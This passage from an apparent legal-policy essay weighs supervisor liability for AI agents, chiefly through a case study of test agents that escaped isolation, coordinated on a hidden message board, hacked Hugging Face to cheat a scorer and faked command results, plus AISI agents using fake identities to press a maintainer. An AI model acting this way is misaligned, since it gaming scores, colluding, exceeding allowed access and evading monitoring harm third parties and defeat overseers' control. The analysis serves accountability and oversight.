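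Yao relies on a different part of the same law, under which a client who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to him is generally not liable for how he does the job. Yao thinks a user who gives an agent only a goal is in a similar position. In one of his examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. In Yao's view, a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

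Unlike a contractor, an agent cannot be sued, which weakens the comparison. Yao therefore moves liability to the developer or deployer, which is sensible for consumers like Heyneman but too generous to a company that deliberately gives an agent vague goals. Yao would reduce a user's protection if the user knowingly granted blanket authority to spend, and a civilian rule should make the same exception for firms.

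Yao's best idea is to require the company that controls an agent's logging to keep tamper-evident logs of the agent's instructions, actions and approvals. If logs were missing or selectively designed, a court could assume that complete logs would have counted against the company, or make the company prove its case. Reed and colleagues observe that monitoring currently creates evidence against the firm that does it, so firms "will naturally prefer ignorance". Yao's rule would counter that incentive, because inadequate logs could also hurt a firm in court.

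Reed and colleagues focus more on regulators than on courts. They argue that the organisation using an agent often lacks both the knowledge and the control to manage its risks, because the firms that built and adapted the agent hold much of both. They say regulators should therefore oversee those suppliers too, either directly or by making users demand information in their contracts. As an interim standard for the agent itself, they suggest that it should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

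That standard works for a single task, but it may be too low for a fleet of agents, whose copies may all make the same mistake at once. It also barely covers the supervisor. It seems fair to expect more of her, since she can watch an agent more closely than she could watch a clerk.

Both Kolt and Reed's group expect AI systems to do much of the monitoring, since people cannot keep up. The securities-law defence suggests treating such a system as part of the firm's procedures. A supervisor could then trust it until she had reason to think it was missing things, though somebody would still have to test it.

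### What command responsibility would add

A country with all these rules would already have most of what command responsibility could offer, but it might still lack personal liability based on power rather than title. The EU's duties fall on organisations, and the UK's reasonable-steps duty falls on people in approved posts. An engineer with a modest title and no staff might hold the only administrator password for 30 payment agents, see one of them paying the same invoice repeatedly, and do nothing. The effective-control test would cover him, but not a manager named on the organisation chart who has no password and no way to get one.

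In an office, the test would need a qualification. If the engineer's director has forbidden him to stop any agent without permission, he has the material ability to stop it but not the authority. The director should then be held responsible first, as long as the engineer has told her what he saw. The idea of judging supervisors by their actual power is not wholly new to civilian law. The jury in Park's case had to consider his actual authority over the warehouse as well as his title, and the SEC looked beyond the job description of Salomon's chief legal officer.

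The other addition is a duty to act after the event, even when it is too late to prevent or reduce the harm. Suppose a letting agency's AI agent turns down applicants with foreign-sounding names for a month, until a routine update happens to fix the problem. The manager finds out afterwards and tells nobody. The UK rule concerns what she did to prevent the discrimination or stop it continuing, but it had stopped before she knew. The lawyers' rule requires remedial action only while the consequences can still be avoided or reduced. Under command responsibility, failing to submit the matter to the authorities is a wrong in itself. Reporting laws sometimes take the same approach, but they usually cover only listed incidents and often bind only the organisation. A general reporting duty on the person in control would give the applicants a chance of learning why they were rejected.

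### What the civilian rules do better

The civilian rules suit ordinary carelessness better than command responsibility does. A regulator can start with a reprimand, suspend a manager for three months or fine her, and reserve a ban for conduct like Gutfreund's. An international court that convicts a superior has to link him to a crime such as murder or pillage. The food and drug cases show, though, that sentences under civilian rules are not always mild. If a legislature copied the food and drug rules for AI agents, it should leave out prison for anyone who did not know of the danger.

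These rules also do not require a guilty subordinate. Food law defines a prohibited event, the UK rule relies on the firm's own breach, and the lawyers' rule treats the assistant's conduct as if it were a human's. The UK rule is probably the easiest to extend to AI agents, because regulated firms already have long lists of duties that an agent can cause them to break. Outside regulated industries, a legislature might have to write such a list.

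The clearest advantage of the civilian rules is the defences they offer. A stockbroking supervisor can read her firm's procedures on her first day and follow them, whereas a commander learns whether his measures were "necessary and reasonable" only when a court rules on them, perhaps 16 years later, as in Bemba's case. The civilian approach is fairer to the supervisor and gives her firm a reason to write its procedures down.

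It also tempts firms to write procedures that look good but catch nothing. The securities statute partly guards against this by requiring procedures that could reasonably be expected to work, but whether procedures for human staff meet that standard is largely a matter of opinion. With AI agents, a firm can test its checks by planting faults. A supervisor should be able to rely on procedures that she has followed and had no reason to doubt, but her firm should have to produce the test results.

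## The July 2026 OpenAI agent break-in measured against the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's supervision of its own agents failed without anyone deliberately introducing a fault. Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody alleges an international crime, so command responsibility applies only by analogy. But the published accounts are detailed enough that we can ask what the people in charge knew and could have done at particular hours.

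### What happened

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software by using a known weakness. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

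They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by posting them on a server meant only to supply software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and most seem to have attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

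The agents reached the internet early on 8 July and were extracting data from Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face locked the last of them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate, and the next day they linked the activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response because their agreement with the company did not cover them. Most of what is known about the supervisors therefore comes from OpenAI, which California is now suing. The table follows the company's technical report and lists what the report leaves out.

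| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Missing from OpenAI's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run | Who they were, whom they advised and why |
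| 5–7 July | Somebody had taken administrator control of the package server, and the trail led to the agents | Took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing | Who approved the restart, and what that person had read |
| 8–13 July | Apparently nothing about the break-in | No response reported | Who was watching the runs |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual activity | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 | When the alert reached someone who could order a stop |

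### Who could have stopped the agents

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and its responders could stop them once they decided to. This is good evidence that the company had effective control throughout. Its control was imperfect, because responders did not find and shut down the last running version of the research model's family until 29 July.

The agents acted slowly enough for people to intervene. They first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, but did not run their own commands on its servers until 16:07, almost eleven and a half hours later. On Sunday 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to stop the runs after an alert. At that pace, an alert at 04:38 that first Saturday would have let them stop the agents by 10:12, nearly six hours before the first command.

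It is much harder to say which person had this control. The on-call staff "advised" on 27 June, which suggests somebody else made the decision, or perhaps nobody did. OpenAI has since given the responders it pages the option to end an experiment, and has promised to clarify who may decide to pause or stop one. The June responders come close to being superiors if they could have stopped the run themselves, but if they could only recommend a stop, they had influence rather than effective control.

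Whoever approved the restart on 7 July is a clearer candidate, because that person could have refused. But data did not start leaving Hugging Face's servers until 11 July, and under the ICC's pre-trial reasoning a superior must still have control when the harm is imminent. A senior manager who could approve the tests on 7 July could probably also have stopped them on 11 July, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish that.

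At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but do not know what. If a person did it, that person had the power to stop the agents during the attack and may have noticed something wrong. If it was routine maintenance, the stop is not evidence either way about anyone's control over the agents.

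The agents also had a hierarchy among themselves. One agent, which had a large budget left and called itself a successor to the board's founder, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. No human had put it in charge, and apparently none knew that it was directing others. A supervisor could still have stopped all the runs without giving that agent an order.

### What they knew, and what they could have found out

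On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of it a week later, and its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test.

"Had reason to know" is a closer question. The responders' information on 27 June was about OpenAI's own agents in the same kind of test, so it was far more specific than general news that agents sometimes misbehave. By 5 July, they also had evidence of an administrator-level break-in. The victim then was OpenAI itself rather than another company, but in both cases agents took over computers they had no permission to control. If notice depends on the kind of breach, as the Krnojelac ruling suggests, the two break-ins seem similar enough.

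The responders have a reasonable defence. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert that they are scanning a network may look like a sign that the test is working. Even an expert could underestimate where it would lead. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators says the incident surprised her, but she had not seen the June alert when the attack happened. People can also be surprised that hundreds of agents cooperated for days even if they could have foreseen that some agent would break into something.

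The leaders' position depends on whether the June findings reached them. OpenAI's report says that when staff repaired the package server on 5 and 6 July, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had found a message board eight days earlier. If the responders recorded this in a report that the leaders could have opened, the leaders had reason to know under the Čelebići test. If the finding never left the on-call team, the leaders probably did not have reason to know, but they could still fail the "should have known" test because they had no system for passing such findings on.

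A reasonable inquiry would have found a lot. OpenAI later found that agents in an unrelated run had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time, and following it up might have revealed the credential use. After the restart, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the new board in its first three hours, many containing words like HELP, ASK and ANSWER. Anyone who had listed the server's contents would have seen them.

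OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system with the benefit of hindsight. But OpenAI was already using the method on its internal coding agents and had not extended it to most research runs, so it is difficult to argue that no reasonable supervisor would have thought of it. METR separately tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and reported in October 2026 that it had gaps.

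Another warning came from ExploitGym's creators, who had said that some of its tasks might be unsolvable. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether anyone had checked for unsolvable tasks before July. Removing them then might have prevented much of the cheating.

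A supervisor could not have relied on the agents to report each other. A soldier who objects to a massacre may tell an officer, but Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Agents also faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

### What they did about it

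OpenAI took some precautions before the attack. It had isolated the test environment, and after the July outage it repaired the package server before restarting the agents. But the repairs addressed the weaknesses the agents had used and not their tendency to look for new ones, and the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

Under the majority's rule in Bemba, OpenAI could choose repairs over a longer pause if it could reasonably expect the repairs to work. Whether it could expect this depends on what the person who approved the restart knew. To someone who knew only that a server had a security flaw, fixing the flaw would have seemed enough. But someone who knew that agents had been working together for weeks to get around the controls had little reason to expect repairs to work, and should have found out what the agents were doing before letting them continue.

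A longer pause would not have been very disruptive either. No customer depended on the tests, and the main model was never meant for release. OpenAI could reply that cybersecurity tests make its models safer. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not explain why they had to run on 7 July rather than later.

As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack while it was under way, and the attack ended because Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Two hours and 40 minutes later, the runs were still going and agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should receive a warning within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they cannot rule out a problem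 within another 30. Under that procedure, staff would have paused the runs by about an hour after the alert, well before the theft.

OpenAI's measures after the attack were much better. It told Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its agent, went public the day after, shut down the research model and let outsiders study the transcripts. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the development of new models while it overhauled its systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack even though, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law on advanced AI did not require it to. Under command responsibility, none of these measures would excuse a failure to prevent the attack.

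### Would the civilian test be met?

Suppose a civilian rule treated an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's computers as a breach. Whoever approved the restart and the leaders responsible for detecting incidents would face a serious case under the "should have known" standard. The June alert, the July takeover and the available monitoring method all support that case. To defend themselves, these people would have to show that they lacked control, or that a reasonable inquiry in the time available would have found nothing.

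The same people would probably not be liable under the "consciously disregarded" standard. Whoever approved the restart had a warning, but OpenAI had acted on it, though inadequately. The leaders say they did not understand what the agents were doing. To prove that they did, an investigator would need something like a message describing the agents' cooperation and a reply telling the team to carry on. Under William Fenrick's wider reading of the standard, it might be enough that leaders knew such reports existed and chose not to read them. There is no public evidence of either.

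The on-call staff are the hardest to place. They knew about misconduct in a run that was still going and advised against stopping the run, which looks like a conscious choice. If the breach is misuse of OpenAI's own server, they may well meet the stricter standard. The case is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, because what they had seen did not clearly indicate it. They may also have been junior employees with no authority to stop anything, and it would be easy to blame them because their advice is on record and their superiors' reasoning isn't.

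### What California has to prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and the BBC, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to impose civil penalties and order the company to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

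Parts of the suit would be unnecessary under command responsibility. The state must show that the nuisance affected a community or a considerable number of people, which may be difficult because the main victim was one company. Under command responsibility, a superior can be liable for a crime against a single person. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, but a commander's public statements are not an element of his liability. The state will also have to connect OpenAI's conduct to the nuisance, but the ICC's judges have not agreed whether a superior's failure must have caused the crime.

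In other respects California has less to prove. It is suing a company, so it does not have to identify the person who approved the restart or show that he could still have stopped the agents on 11 July. It also does not have to show that an agent committed a crime.

Knowing that a product is dangerous is different from knowing, or having reason to know, that particular agents are about to break into something, so Bonta's statement that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" does not by itself meet the knowledge test. A more important allegation for command responsibility, reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026), is that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report does not identify the incidents. If many happened before 7 July and managers heard about them, they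 would be the best evidence of notice in the case. If OpenAI discovered most of them when it searched its records afterwards, they mainly show that its monitoring was poor.

The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). This accusation is relevant to the duty to report, because an account that leaves out who knew what would be of little use to the authorities. If the suit makes OpenAI produce its internal messages, they could fill most of the gaps in the table.

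### The test at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident the same month. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to put malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

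OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). This makes a superior easier to identify, because whoever approved those conditions decided what the agents could reach and could have required a person to approve any message to an outsider. Anthropic had built the model and presumably agreed to supply it without the usual filters, since that version was not on sale. But Anthropic would be a second superior only if it could watch the runs and stop them, which is unclear from the published reports.

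The institute detected the incident on 28 July, a week after OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face. If the runs started after that announcement, its staff had a recent example of what agents might do in such a test, though mostly from another developer's model. They could also have held a small trial beforehand on an imitation of the internet, although agents might behave differently there. Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, were bad. If runs are independent, a trial of 20 with the same mix of models has about an 82% chance of including at least one bad run. It is unclear from the reports whether staff held such a trial, or whether anyone was watching the real runs live.

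The two cases therefore pose different problems for an investigator. OpenAI was clearly the organisation in control, because it built the model, ran the test and owned the computers, but its report does not identify the person in control. At the institute, the model came from another company, but the decision to connect it to the internet points to a small group of people who could have decided not to.

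Anthropic has described four other incidents in which nobody made this decision. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Nobody knew about the connection, so nobody could have consciously disregarded it. But someone should have known, because trying to open a public web page from inside the test would have revealed the connection in about a minute.
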